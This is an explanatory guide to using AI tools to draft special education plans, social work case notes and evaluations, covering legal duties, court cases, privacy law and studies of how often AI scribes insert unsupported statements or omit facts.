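# Using AI to draft special education plans, case notes and evaluations

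## The records, the people they describe, and what an error can do

Teachers, social workers, psychologists and other assessors write special education plans, case notes and evaluations about the children, disabled people and families in difficulty who use public services. Schools, councils and courts rely on these records to decide what teaching a disabled child gets or whether a child can stay at home. Since about 2023, many of the professionals who write these records have drafted them with artificial intelligence, either by typing instructions into a chatbot or by recording a conversation for software to write up. A human professional, the signer, still approves the record and puts their name to it.

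### Special education plans

In the United States the main document is the individualized education program (IEP). The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) gives states money on condition that they provide every eligible disabled child with a "free appropriate public education", and the IEP sets out what that means for each child. More than 8 million students have an IEP, according to *Overworked and understaffed*, a May 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR.

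A team writes it. The federal regulation, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Individualized Education Programs*, gives the parents a seat on that team beside the child's teachers, an official who knows what the school district can provide, and someone able to interpret test results. The document must contain:

- the child's present levels of academic achievement and functional performance;
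- measurable annual goals, and how the school will measure and report progress towards them;
- the special education, related services and aids that the school will provide;
- an explanation of any time the child will spend apart from nondisabled children;
- any accommodations the child needs in state and district tests;
- the start date of the services and their anticipated frequency, location and duration.

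A plan's goals have to meet the needs that the child's disability creates, and its services have to help the child reach those goals, so a wrong sentence under present levels can distort everything below it.

The IEP binds the school. A district must have one in effect for each eligible child when the school year begins, and it must tell every teacher involved what the plan requires them to do. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE–1* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a school must offer a plan it can reasonably expect to produce progress suited to the child's circumstances. Parents who think the plan falls short can seek mediation, then a formal hearing, then a lawsuit. The Court added that by the time a dispute reaches a judge, the court may expect school authorities to give a "cogent and responsive explanation" of their decisions. A teacher who cannot explain why a goal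 is in the plan will have difficulty defending it then, even if software wrote it.

Small differences in wording can decide such disputes. In *Los Angeles Unified School District v. A.O.* (2024), the proposed IEP for a deaf three-year-old with cochlear implants offered speech therapy "one to ten times per week" for a total of thirty minutes. That could have meant one half-hour session or ten three-minute sessions, and a therapist could not have worked on the skills the girl needed in five or six minutes. School officials never mentioned the range at the meeting, and her parents found it when they read the document at home. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the vagueness by itself had denied her an appropriate education, though it would have accepted a range of one to three sessions. One judge dissented, partly because the parents could have asked for clarification. The majority answered that the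 district had the duty to be clear.

Once a plan is in force, courts are more forgiving. Only a "material" failure to carry it out breaks the law, a test that Kors criticises in the *University of Chicago Law Review* as vague and unpredictable. So a family may have a stronger claim over a badly written plan than over a few missed sessions.

A student who needs adjustments but not special education may have a Section 504 plan instead. It is named after a section of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 that forbids disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. Typical adjustments are extra time on tests or a seat near the teacher. Federal rules don't list required contents for a Section 504 plan as they do for an IEP, so it is often much shorter, but the school must still carry it out. England's counterpart of the IEP is the education, health and care plan. A local authority issues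 the plan and must secure the special educational provision it specifies.

### Case notes

A case note is a social worker's dated record of a contact, observation or decision, such as a home visit, a phone call with the police or a choice not to act. It doesn't entitle anyone to anything, and its legal weight comes from how other people later use it.

In England, a case note goes into a file that also holds summaries, assessments, reviews and plans, according to O'Keefe's *Case Recording in Child Protection*. *What makes an effective case record* (2019), guidance from Ofsted, the inspectorate of children's services, adds chronologies and court reports. Managers read these files to supervise the work, and the next social worker reads them to learn the case. The child may ask for the file as an adult, to learn the reasons for decisions that shaped their childhood.

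Courts also read these records. In care proceedings, an English local authority asks the Family Court to place a child in its care, and Redbridge Council lists records of key discussions with the family among the documents for such a case. Notes of a visit can reach the judge directly or through a report or court statement, according to Surrey Children's Services' *Recording policy and guidelines*. The same manual repeats a judge's instruction, from a 2018 case, that social workers must make their notes at the time and keep them coherent. The family-law blogger suesspiciousminds discusses the case, which concerned a two-month-old with a broken collarbone, in *Social worker on the naughty step*. The social worker had taken handwritten notes of the parents' explanations and typed up a version later. The ruling does not bind other courts.

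Much of this material is hearsay, a report of what somebody else said or saw. Family courts admit it, but in the Family Court case *Re A (A Child)* (2015), Sir James Munby, then the most senior family judge in England and Wales, warned councils how fragile it is. If a parent denies in the witness box what the file contains, a council that cannot produce someone with first-hand knowledge may be unable to prove the point. A note can therefore be important evidence if nobody disputes it, but if somebody does, its weight depends on what the signer actually remembers.

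### Evaluations

An evaluation is a written assessment in which a professional states a judgement. In American schools it comes before the IEP, because a child must qualify for special education before anyone writes a plan, according to the federal rules collected by the Center for Parent Information and Resources. When the question is whether a child has a specific learning disability, each member of the group that decides eligibility must certify in writing whether the report reflects their own conclusion, and anyone who disagrees must submit a separate statement.

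Evaluations also shape the plan that follows. The Los Angeles district assessed the deaf girl a month before offering her an IEP and concluded that she was not ready for a general classroom without support. It then proposed a program that kept her apart from hearing children for 85% of the time, which the judges found unlawful.

In social work an evaluation may state how much risk a child faces, whether a parent can cope or how much help an adult needs at home. It rarely binds anyone, but others use it as the starting point for their arguments. In *Re A*, a council had assessed a baby's father and grandparents as unsuitable carers in two unsigned, undated documents. The council relied on these when it planned to have strangers adopt the boy, who had been in foster care since his birth in January 2014. In February 2015 the judge, Sir James Munby, called the council's case "a tottering edifice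 built on inadequate foundations", dismissed its applications and sent the child to his father.

### What a language model does, and how its drafts go wrong

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user gives it an instruction and some material, such as test scores or last year's plan, and it writes a draft piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it further to follow instructions and keep to the point. The draft is fluent and usually reads as if someone in the profession wrote it.

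An AI transcription tool, which doctors call an ambient scribe, records a conversation and turns the speech into text, and a language model then drafts a note from that text. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) points out that speech recognition has become far more accurate with newer models. Mistakes can still enter when the software mishears or when the model writes the note.

The source material is whatever the draft should be faithful to: a recording, a transcript, a test score, an earlier file or the worker's own observation. An unsupported statement, commonly called a hallucination, is text in the draft that the source material does not back up. Some products check drafts against the source, but the basic process of predicting text does not include this check, and an invented sentence reads like an accurate one. Social workers have found invented statements in their drafts, including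 suicidal thoughts that nobody had expressed, according to a summary of interview research by CASCAIDr, an English organisation that advises on social care law.

Support is a relation between two texts, so a statement can have support and still be false. This happens when last year's file contains a mistake and the model repeats it.

An omission is something important in the source material that the draft leaves out. It is harder to spot, because the reader has nothing on the page to doubt, and people can disagree about what was important. The clearest evidence from social care comes from LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (August 2025), which reported that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. A council that reads a milder account of a woman's needs may offer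 her less care. The finding covers one model, and models have changed since. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a court report that understated the risk to a child.

### How one false sentence travels

Most clerical errors are easy to notice because they conflict with other records. Somebody sees that a date of birth doesn't match the one on another form, and fixes it. An invented remark in a home visit note is harder to catch because no other record conflicts with it, and only the people who were in the room could contradict it.

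One of those people is the child, parent, patient or client whom the record describes, and that person is badly placed to object. They may be a small child, an adult with dementia, or a parent who has never seen the note. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, acknowledges in its *Professional standards guidance* that there is almost always an imbalance of power between social worker and client. American parents of disabled children are better off, with a seat on the IEP team and a free copy of the IEP, but the parents in Los Angeles still left their meeting without knowing what the document contained.

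Records are often passed on because staff are doing their jobs properly. When a disabled child changes school, the eCFR rules require the new school to take reasonable steps to obtain the old school's records promptly, and to provide comparable services in the meantime. Social work files exist partly so that a new worker can pick up a case. In *Re A*, the second social worker largely accepted the first one's factual assumptions, and the court-appointed guardian representing the child relied on the council's papers because the history was "well documented".

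In a hypothetical case, an English social worker visits a mother with a four-month-old baby and, with her consent, records the conversation. The mother mentions that she dozed off on the sofa the day before while the baby slept in the cot. The AI transcription tool's draft reads, "Ms Hall said she had fallen asleep on the sofa with the baby." Sleeping with a baby on a sofa sharply raises the risk of sudden infant death, so the sentence is a serious warning. The rest of the draft is accurate, and the social worker, who has three more notes to finish that evening, signs it without correcting the error.

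Six weeks later a manager compiles a chronology, and the sentence becomes the entry "Unsafe sleeping (sofa)." The social worker changes jobs. Her replacement writes an assessment from the file and concludes that the mother has exposed her baby to danger. At a child protection conference the mother denies it, and the minutes record that she does not accept the concern. The professionals there, who had been undecided between voluntary support and a formal child protection plan, choose the plan. By now the council has deleted the recording, and everyone after the first social worker has acted reasonably on what the file contained.

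This sequence can happen without AI. In *Re A* the father told the first social worker that as a schoolboy he had been at a railway accident that killed two of his friends. She phoned the police. She wrote in her chronology that there was "no evidence to support" his having been there, but wrote in her case note of the same day that someone had "confirmed" he was not. Only the second version meant that he had lied, and the council went to court alleging that he appeared to have done so. It dropped the allegation during the final hearing, a year after the phone call. His denials on other matters had also counted against him. The second social worker wrote that his past lack of openness made it hard to accept what he said as true.

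Munby could not establish which of the two entries was correct, and the council could not tell him. A recording of the call would have settled the question, which is an argument for transcription tools, provided somebody keeps the audio and listens to it.

In a school, the harm would more likely be the loss of a service. If a draft IEP states that a boy moves between classrooms without help, when his teacher has noted that he does so only with an aide, the team could cut the aide's hours. The family would have to notice the error before they could challenge it.

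### Why staff turn to AI

Teachers use AI for this paperwork mainly to save time. In the 2024–25 school year, 45 American states reported shortages of special education teachers, according to NPR, and turnover was worse in schools that serve mostly low-income students. The teachers who remain must still complete the legally required paperwork on top of their teaching. Mary Acebu, who teaches at a middle school in Bay Point, California, used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four IEP goals for one student, leafing through a thick binder of state standards to match each goal. She now uses chatbots that she has set up for the purpose, and goes home soon after the last bell. Her colleague Paul Stone, a special educator at the school for 22 years, was sceptical until the number of students he served rose sharply. He told NPR that he would like to see the work split in two, "one paperwork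 job and one working with the kids". In one national survey, 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help develop a student's plan.

Social workers describe similar pressures. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* lists financial pressure, staff shortages and administrative burden as motives for using AI scribes. CASCAIDr adds high turnover and backlogs. Some of the social workers reported that the tools saved them a lot of time and captured detail better, and for some disabled or neurodivergent staff the tools had transformed the job. But a worker who adopts a tool because they are short of time also has little time to check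 what it writes. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the institute argues that the tools could free social workers to spend considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed drafts could do serious harm.

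## Choosing what AI drafts, and from what material

Professionals can use AI to transcribe a conversation, tidy their notes, summarise a file, propose an outline, write a whole note or plan, or recommend a decision. The further along this list they go, the more the model determines the content of the record. Mistakes also accumulate, because each new text is based on the one before.

### Transcription only

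Speech recognition software predicts the words most likely to match each stretch of a recording, using the sound and the words that came before. If a television is on or two people talk at once, it relies more on what people usually say and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. "I can manage the stairs" and "I can't manage the stairs" differ by one weak consonant, which in a care assessment might decide whether someone gets help at home. The software also has to identify who is speaking, and a record that attributes the grandmother's remark to the mother is false even if every word is correct.

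Silence can cause errors too, because a model trained to produce likely text may produce some even when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper service and found entirely invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions. These were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, as recordings of people with aphasia, a language impairment, often have. Newer systems are more accurate, but assessors still record many people who speak slowly, and children who don't answer.

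Some of this risk comes from the products' design. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE argues that vendors use language models to fill gaps in poor audio, which makes both plausible text and fabrication more likely. Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days as standard, after which nobody can check a disputed line against the recording.

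A plain transcript is the easiest kind of draft to check, as long as the recording is kept, and it leaves the worker to decide what mattered. But an hour's conversation runs to perhaps 9,000 words, and the worker still has to write the note. The transcript also leaves out anything nobody mentioned, such as a bruise or an empty fridge.

Few busy teams will want to stop there. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Stephen Morgan likens the tool Magic Notes to "a Dictaphone and a typist". Morgan runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, which uses the tool and requires staff to edit every note. Morgan also describes the tool listing the actions from a supervision meeting. To do that, the software has to select which remarks counted as agreements, which a typist doesn't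 do.

### Tidying the worker's own notes

A worker can also type or dictate rough notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into a proper entry. The model writes a new text from the notes rather than correcting them in place as a spelling checker would, so any sentence can change, including the ones that were fine.

Asking a model for a professional tone can lead it to add claims that aren't in the notes. It might rewrite "Dad loud, stood up twice, said nobody listens" as "Father became agitated and adopted a confrontational manner." The worker recorded only what the father did and said, but the draft describes his mood and attitude. Polite phrasing can also soften a record, turning "kitchen filthy, no food in" into "home conditions require some improvement". The model may also guess at abbreviations, such as "PT twice a week", which could mean physical therapy or part-time attendance.

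Rothera and Macdonald (2025) studied how English social workers and their teachers use AI, on behalf of the profession's regulator. Social workers and employers told them they also feared that AI would alter people's voices in case records. A child's exact words may be the best evidence in a note, and a formal rewrite can easily lose them. The simplest protection is to put those words in quotation marks and check afterwards that they haven't changed.

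With that precaution, tidying is among the safer uses. The worker was in the room and the notes are short, so checking the draft against them takes a minute or two. The notes can also include things that a microphone doesn't pick up. The help matters most to people who find writing hard. In an English pilot at Swindon Borough Council, an AI tool particularly benefited staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). But anything the worker forgot to write down stays missing, and the polished prose makes thin notes look complete.

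### Summarising a file

Recent models can read hundreds of pages at once, but if a file is too long, the software may summarise the parts separately and combine the results, or search for passages that look relevant and give the model only those. Any of these steps can drop a fact or lose its date or source, so that "grandmother alleged in 2019 that he drank" becomes "history of alcohol misuse". People make similar mistakes, as the two conflicting entries about the father in *Re A* showed.

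People making serious decisions already read such summaries. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in much of the UK, now attaches an AI summary to each referral before a caseworker reads it. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, puts the volume at 1,200 cases a month and found no published accuracy figure. In English special education, Hirschmann and de Coverley, in *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, describe a tool in Stoke-on-Trent that takes information from psychologists' reports and writes it into the plan. Paraphrasing a report could change what the council must provide. If the psychologist wrote that a child "requires" weekly therapy and the plan says the child "would benefit from" it, the family loses a provision it could have enforced.

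Many files are too long for a new worker to read before the first visit, and reading a good summary is better than reading nothing. But the reader can't see what a summary leaves out, and LSE's finding that one model played down women's needs shows that omissions can affect some groups more than others. It is therefore safer to use a summary as an index to the file than as a replacement for it. The worker can ask for a page number beside each statement, then open the pages that matter to the decision. Models sometimes give a wrong page number, but a worker who opens the page will notice.

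### Producing an outline

When AI is used for an outline, it generates headings, an order or a list of questions to cover, and the professional writes the sentences. The professional can request an outline by giving only the type of document and its legal requirements, without mentioning the person, which removes most of the privacy problem. Researchers at Georgetown University have proposed limiting IEP software to outlines.

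An AI-drafted outline is unlikely to contain factual errors, because it makes few claims about anyone. But its headings affect what the writer covers. A heading such as "Substance misuse" encourages the writer to put something under it, and a topic without a heading may never come up. Outlines also tend to be generic, since the model draws on what such documents usually contain. They save less time than full drafts, and most staff turned to AI to save time.

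### Writing full prose

To draft a complete note, an AI transcription tool gives its language model the transcript, instructions and often a template, which the model fills in from top to bottom. Any transcription error can end up in the note, reworded so that it no longer looks like a mishearing.

Templates can also lead AI to record things nobody discussed. For example, a home visit form may have a field for the child's sleeping arrangements. If sleep didn't come up during the visit, the accurate entry is "not discussed". But most completed forms have something in that field, so the AI may well write "No concerns reported", and a later reader will take that to mean the social worker asked. A team can reduce the problem by telling the software to leave a field blank when the transcript doesn't cover it, and by testing the software with recordings that deliberately skip topics.

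The text can also vary by chance, because the software usually picks among the likely next words with some randomness. The same transcript can yield a note that calls the mother "tearful" on one run and "tired" on the next. Some products let an administrator reduce the randomness, though the wording may still change when the vendor updates the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute linked unpredictable output to "harmful inaccuracies being incorporated into official documents" in a passage quoted by CARE (2026), a British Christian charity. Because drafts vary, a worker who dislikes one can also generate new ones until one suits them, and the file may contain no record of the discarded versions.

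The strongest argument for full drafts is that they save time. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that in the Swindon pilot, the average time to write up an assessment of an adult's care needs fell from 4 hours to 1.5. The assessment conversation was also cut from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which the department counts as a gain. It may be one if the social worker previously spent much of the conversation typing, but a shorter conversation may also give the person less chance to raise something difficult. The department's announcement includes no measure of whether the assessments were as good. Its *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) acknowledges that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans "is currently limited".

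The law requires an IEP to be personalised. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, argues that a plan likely fails IDEA's requirements if AI writes it from little information about the student and without significant review by a teacher, K-12 Dive reports. In CDT's 2025 survey of 275 special education teachers, 15% had used AI to write a whole IEP or Section 504 plan and 21% to write only the narrative part. About a third had used it for narrower tasks, such as spotting trends in a student's progress or choosing accommodations.

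A more basic objection is that writing is part of professional thinking. To write an account of a visit, a social worker has to decide what was important and explain how one thing led to another, and she may notice that she never asked who collects the child from school. If AI gives her a finished draft, she may only check whether it looks right. Social work educators told Rothera and Macdonald that they feared over-reliance on AI could erode critical thinking and professional decision-making. This is a concern, not a measured effect, but whoever signs the record may later have to explain those decisions to a court.

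Defenders of AI drafting reply that much of the paperwork involves no thinking, and that tired staff writing late in the evening don't think well either. Dumfries and Galloway found that its children's social workers spent a third of their time on administration and worked nine unpaid hours a week. The AI tool the council piloted saved staff up to nine hours a week. Morgan adds that some staff used to spend 30 to 40% of their time in complex meetings taking notes, and can now use that time to discuss the case.

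Both arguments hold, but for different parts of the document. Recording who attended and what they said takes little judgement, and a worker loses little by checking a draft instead of writing it herself. The objection applies to the analysis. A worker can protect that part by dictating her own conclusions for three minutes after the visit, before she opens the draft.

### Stating a judgement

At the far end of the scale, the user asks the model what to conclude, for instance whether a child is at risk of significant harm. The model generates its answer as it does any other text, from the material supplied and the patterns it learned in training, so it can't consider anything the worker noticed but didn't type. It can add reasons, but these are also generated text and may not match what in the input led to the answer.

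According to Kenney, in *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans*, materials backed by England's Department for Education allow staff to use AI for first drafts of support plans for pupils with special educational needs. Under this guidance, staff should not let AI decide whether a pupil has such needs, or write contributions to statutory plans without significant professional review. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Childrens Social Care* rules out decisions made without human involvement if they significantly affect children or families.

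An AI draft can also include a judgement that nobody asked for. "The parents showed limited insight" reads like description, but it is a conclusion about parenting capacity. A signer who accepts it adopts a judgement the model generated, even under a formal rule that a human decides.

Supporters of AI advice point out that judgements vary a great deal between workers, and that a second opinion is often hard to get. The safer way to get one from AI is to reach a conclusion first, then ask which facts in the note count against it and what is missing. A worker can also ask the tool to check whether a draft IEP contains every element the law requires, and in both cases the worker still makes the decision.

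### Consumer chatbots and approved tools

The choice of product matters as much as the choice of task. A teacher who opens a personal chatbot account accepts the company's standard terms, and the school has no contract with the company. CDT warns that any student information in a query can go to the company, which will probably store it. Depending on the terms and settings, the company may also use it to train future models. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* adds that some tools collect a school's location, IP address and browser details, and that companies may sell such data. The chat history stays in the teacher's own account, where the school can't easily find it if a parent asks for the child's records or the teacher leaves.

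With an approved system, the employer signs the contract and can forbid training on the data, set a deletion date, limit who may see the text and keep a log of use. The product's name doesn't show which terms apply, because many companies sell a business version of the same chatbot under stricter terms. A privacy review doesn't test accuracy, but Parker notes that employers are less likely to evaluate staff's unofficial "shadow use" of general chatbots than to evaluate dedicated tools.

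Rothera and Macdonald found that developers can build specialised systems around social work values, but that many care providers can't afford them. A flawed template in a council's system can also affect every note that uses it. Many staff have no approved option. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, reports that many American school districts have no policy on how teachers may use AI. Banning AI without offering an alternative may push overworked staff to use it on their own phones.

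### What privacy law requires first

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is the main U.S. law on the privacy of student records, and it covers schools that receive federal education money. In general, a school needs a parent's signed and dated consent before it discloses personally identifiable information from a student's education records. Once the student turns 18, the student gives consent instead. A teacher who pastes a draft IEP into an outside company's chatbot has disclosed its contents to that company.

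Schools seldom collect consent for each piece of software. They rely on a FERPA exception that lets them treat a contractor as a "school official". The contractor must do work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff, and may use the records only for the agreed purpose. The school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains them. A district can write these conditions into a contract, but a teacher who accepts a free chatbot's terms will rarely get them. The risk of breaking FERPA therefore depends on the version of the chatbot and on the district's agreement with the vendor. IDEA and many states add their own confidentiality rules.

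In the UK, the school or council is responsible for the data under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, usually its public duties rather than the person's consent, and a further legal condition for sensitive information such as health. A mother's agreement to a recording therefore doesn't settle whether the council may process it. A written contract must require the vendor to follow the school or council's instructions when handling the data. The school or council must also tell people how it uses their data and collect no more than it needs.

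If the use is likely to create a high risk to people, the organisation must first complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how it will reduce them. Recording vulnerable families with new technology will usually require one. Morgan says that Dumfries and Galloway concluded in its assessment that it was gathering the same data as before with an additional tool. This conclusion is easier to accept for the finished note than for the audio, which also captures asides, visitors and tone of voice.

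Detailed official advice is still changing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is reviewing its AI guidance because of a 2025 Act, according to *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026), which was written for Scottish health and care bodies. In November, the government published non-statutory guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026).

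Leaving out names helps, but only to a point. The Department for Education gives the example of an administrator who uses a free tool to draft an email about a pupil's behaviour, then adds the name and class. That works for a routine letter, but the facts in an evaluation can identify a child even without a name. In a small district, there may be only one deaf three-year-old with cochlear implants. Under FERPA, whether a record is anonymous depends partly on what other information is available, and the English school guidance warns that details which seem anonymous may identify a pupil when matched with other data.

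### Matching the use to the document

The limits below assume an approved tool and a signer who checks the draft.

| Part of the document | AI use a signer can defend |
|---|---|
| Names, dates, test scores, service hours | None; copy from the original record |
| What people said at a visit or meeting | Transcript and draft note, checked against the audio |
| What the worker saw | Tidying of the worker's own notes |
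| History from earlier files | Summary with page numbers; the worker opens the pages that matter |
| Present levels in an IEP | Draft prose from scores and observations the teacher supplies |
| IEP goals | Outline or suggested wording, which the team adapts to the child |
| Eligibility, risk, parenting capacity | None for the conclusion; a check for gaps once the professional has written it |

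## Testing a drafting tool: how often the text is wrong

Nearly all the measured error rates for AI-drafted records come from medical notes, because medical researchers have recordings of consultations to check the drafts against. Schools and social work have almost nothing comparable. The medical figures show what kinds of mistake to expect, since in a home visit, as in a clinic visit, a professional asks questions and software writes up the answers. But a council or school district that wants its own error rate has to measure it, because much of a case note describes how people behaved, which is harder for a reviewer to check than a fact such as the name of a drug.

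The study closest to social work, *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, used written notes rather than recordings. It examined 20 notes that psychiatrists had written and a language model had rewritten, and found 134 errors, an average of 6.7 per note. The most common was speculation, found in 19 of the 20 notes. The model also misinterpreted psychiatric terms and made the language more emotional. The researchers present these numbers as a description of the 20 notes, not a general rate, but the results suggest that chatbots that tidy a worker's own notes also need testing.

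### An audit of three commercial scribes

The fullest recent count is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), which ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI transcription tools and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were 57 recorded British primary care appointments in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios written by the team. Two tools worked from audio. The third received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation.

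AI models did most of the searching for errors. One model compared every note with its transcript twelve times, looking for a particular fault on eleven of the passes and for anything else on the remaining pass. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived amount to roughly 265 distinct errors, because several passes often caught the same mistake.

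Of the notes tested, 177 (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error. The rates for the three tools were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products because they didn't all receive the consultations in the same form. The tool with the lowest rate worked from a transcript, so mishearing can't explain its errors.

Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%, and the rest fitted none of these classes. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The next largest group was invented names and sexes. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". One tool often left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient,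 and the other two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

Several of these mistakes would be harmful in a social work file. A tool that describes an examination after a phone call might also describe a home that the worker didn't visit. One note recorded a heart test as done when the clinic still had to book it, and a tool could likewise record a planned referral as made. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but notes from two of the tools recorded the thumb splint as applied. People often correct themselves when they talk about their families, so the same error could appear in a social work note.

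The test set-up explains part of the error rate. The tools had no patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex, and no consultation date beyond what their own software provided. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing which items the AI reviewers had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine. This suggests that the headline error rate is too low by a clinician's standard. However, the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so they may have tended to agree with whatever had been flagged.

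Fox and colleagues build evaluation software commercially, so they have an interest in the subject, but they used none of their products in the study and have published their prompts and verdicts. They measured only what the tools wrote, not which errors a doctor would have caught before signing.

### How the review standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much their review standard, the rule for what counts as an error, mattered. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, back to one of the AI reviewers with the same evidence and settings, and changed only the instruction. Originally, they had told the model to refute a finding if doing so was at all defensible, and to reject it when unsure. This time, they told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

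The share of possible errors that the model verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and no possible error went from verified to unverified. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Changing the reviewer had a smaller effect. Under the original strict instruction, the other developer's model found an error in 54.8% of the same notes.

A buyer could therefore hear that about a quarter of a tool's notes contain an error, or that nearly all do, and both figures would be accurate. Suppose a mother says "I'm managing" and the draft reads "Mother reports that she is coping well". A reviewer with a strict definition of an error might accept that as a paraphrase, while one who flags anything worth correcting would want "well" removed.

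Inferences cause much of the disagreement. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a study of AI summaries of calls about heart attack patients, raters labelled some statements as hallucinations because the model had inferred them and nobody had said them on the call. For instance, the model concluded from the vital signs that a patient was stable. The raters didn't report these inferences as inaccurate. Fox and colleagues cite a software company's study in which counting reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

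Doctors may welcome a sensible inference, but a child protection record needs a stricter rule. A drafting tool might infer "the parents were hostile" from raised voices, when a court may want to know what the parents did. A social work test should count any such conclusion as an unsupported statement unless the worker said it.

Different standards also help explain why published figures vary so widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In earlier audits, human reviewers classed 54% to 86% of the errors they found as omissions, compared with 23.1% in the August audit, where the AI reviewers often did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere else in the note, even under the wrong heading.

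### From sentences to whole notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 set-ups, most of them different instructions or workflows for a language model. Each set-up drafted notes from 25 consultation transcripts, for 450 notes in total. Fifty doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence, two doctors to a note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The doctors also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a tool for drafting notes, and the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

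An error rate of 1.47% sounds small, but people sign notes, not sentences. If each sentence has a 98.53% chance of being sound, and errors fall independently of one another, the chance that all 30 sentences in a note are sound is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times:

1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

So about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one unsupported statement, as would 59% of 60-sentence notes and 95% of 200-sentence evaluations. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 unsupported sentences as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. About 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one major unsupported statement.

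Errors probably aren't independent. If a tool confuses two speakers, it can get several sentences wrong in the same note, so the errors are concentrated in fewer notes. The August audit allows a rough check. It found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did. This suggests that the simple calculation gives a slightly high figure.

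Omissions were more common than unsupported statements but less often major. The average note in the Asgari study had 3.8 omissions, and there were about two major omissions for every three notes. Of the unsupported statements, 44% were major, and these occurred most often in the plan, the part of a medical note that lists what other people should do.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. One rewrite cut major omissions across the 25 notes from 24 to 10. Another change, which had the model list the facts in the transcript and then write the note from that list, raised major unsupported statements from 4 to 25. A test's results therefore apply only to the tool, template and settings that the organisation tried.

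### Tests on real patients and on approved products

The August audit and the Asgari study both used staged conversations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a tool for 7,545 notes and rated 356 drafts of their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they found errors in how the draft recorded something that had been discussed, such as attributing it to the wrong person. They had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts.

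In 19 drafts (5.3%), a physician found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't the plan. Another, whose error the physician rated less severe, left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation of assisted living, both of which a social worker arranging care would need.

The physicians had volunteered, and they judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed some errors. Their 18% for omissions is still close to the result of the August audit, where 15.4% of notes had at least one omission.

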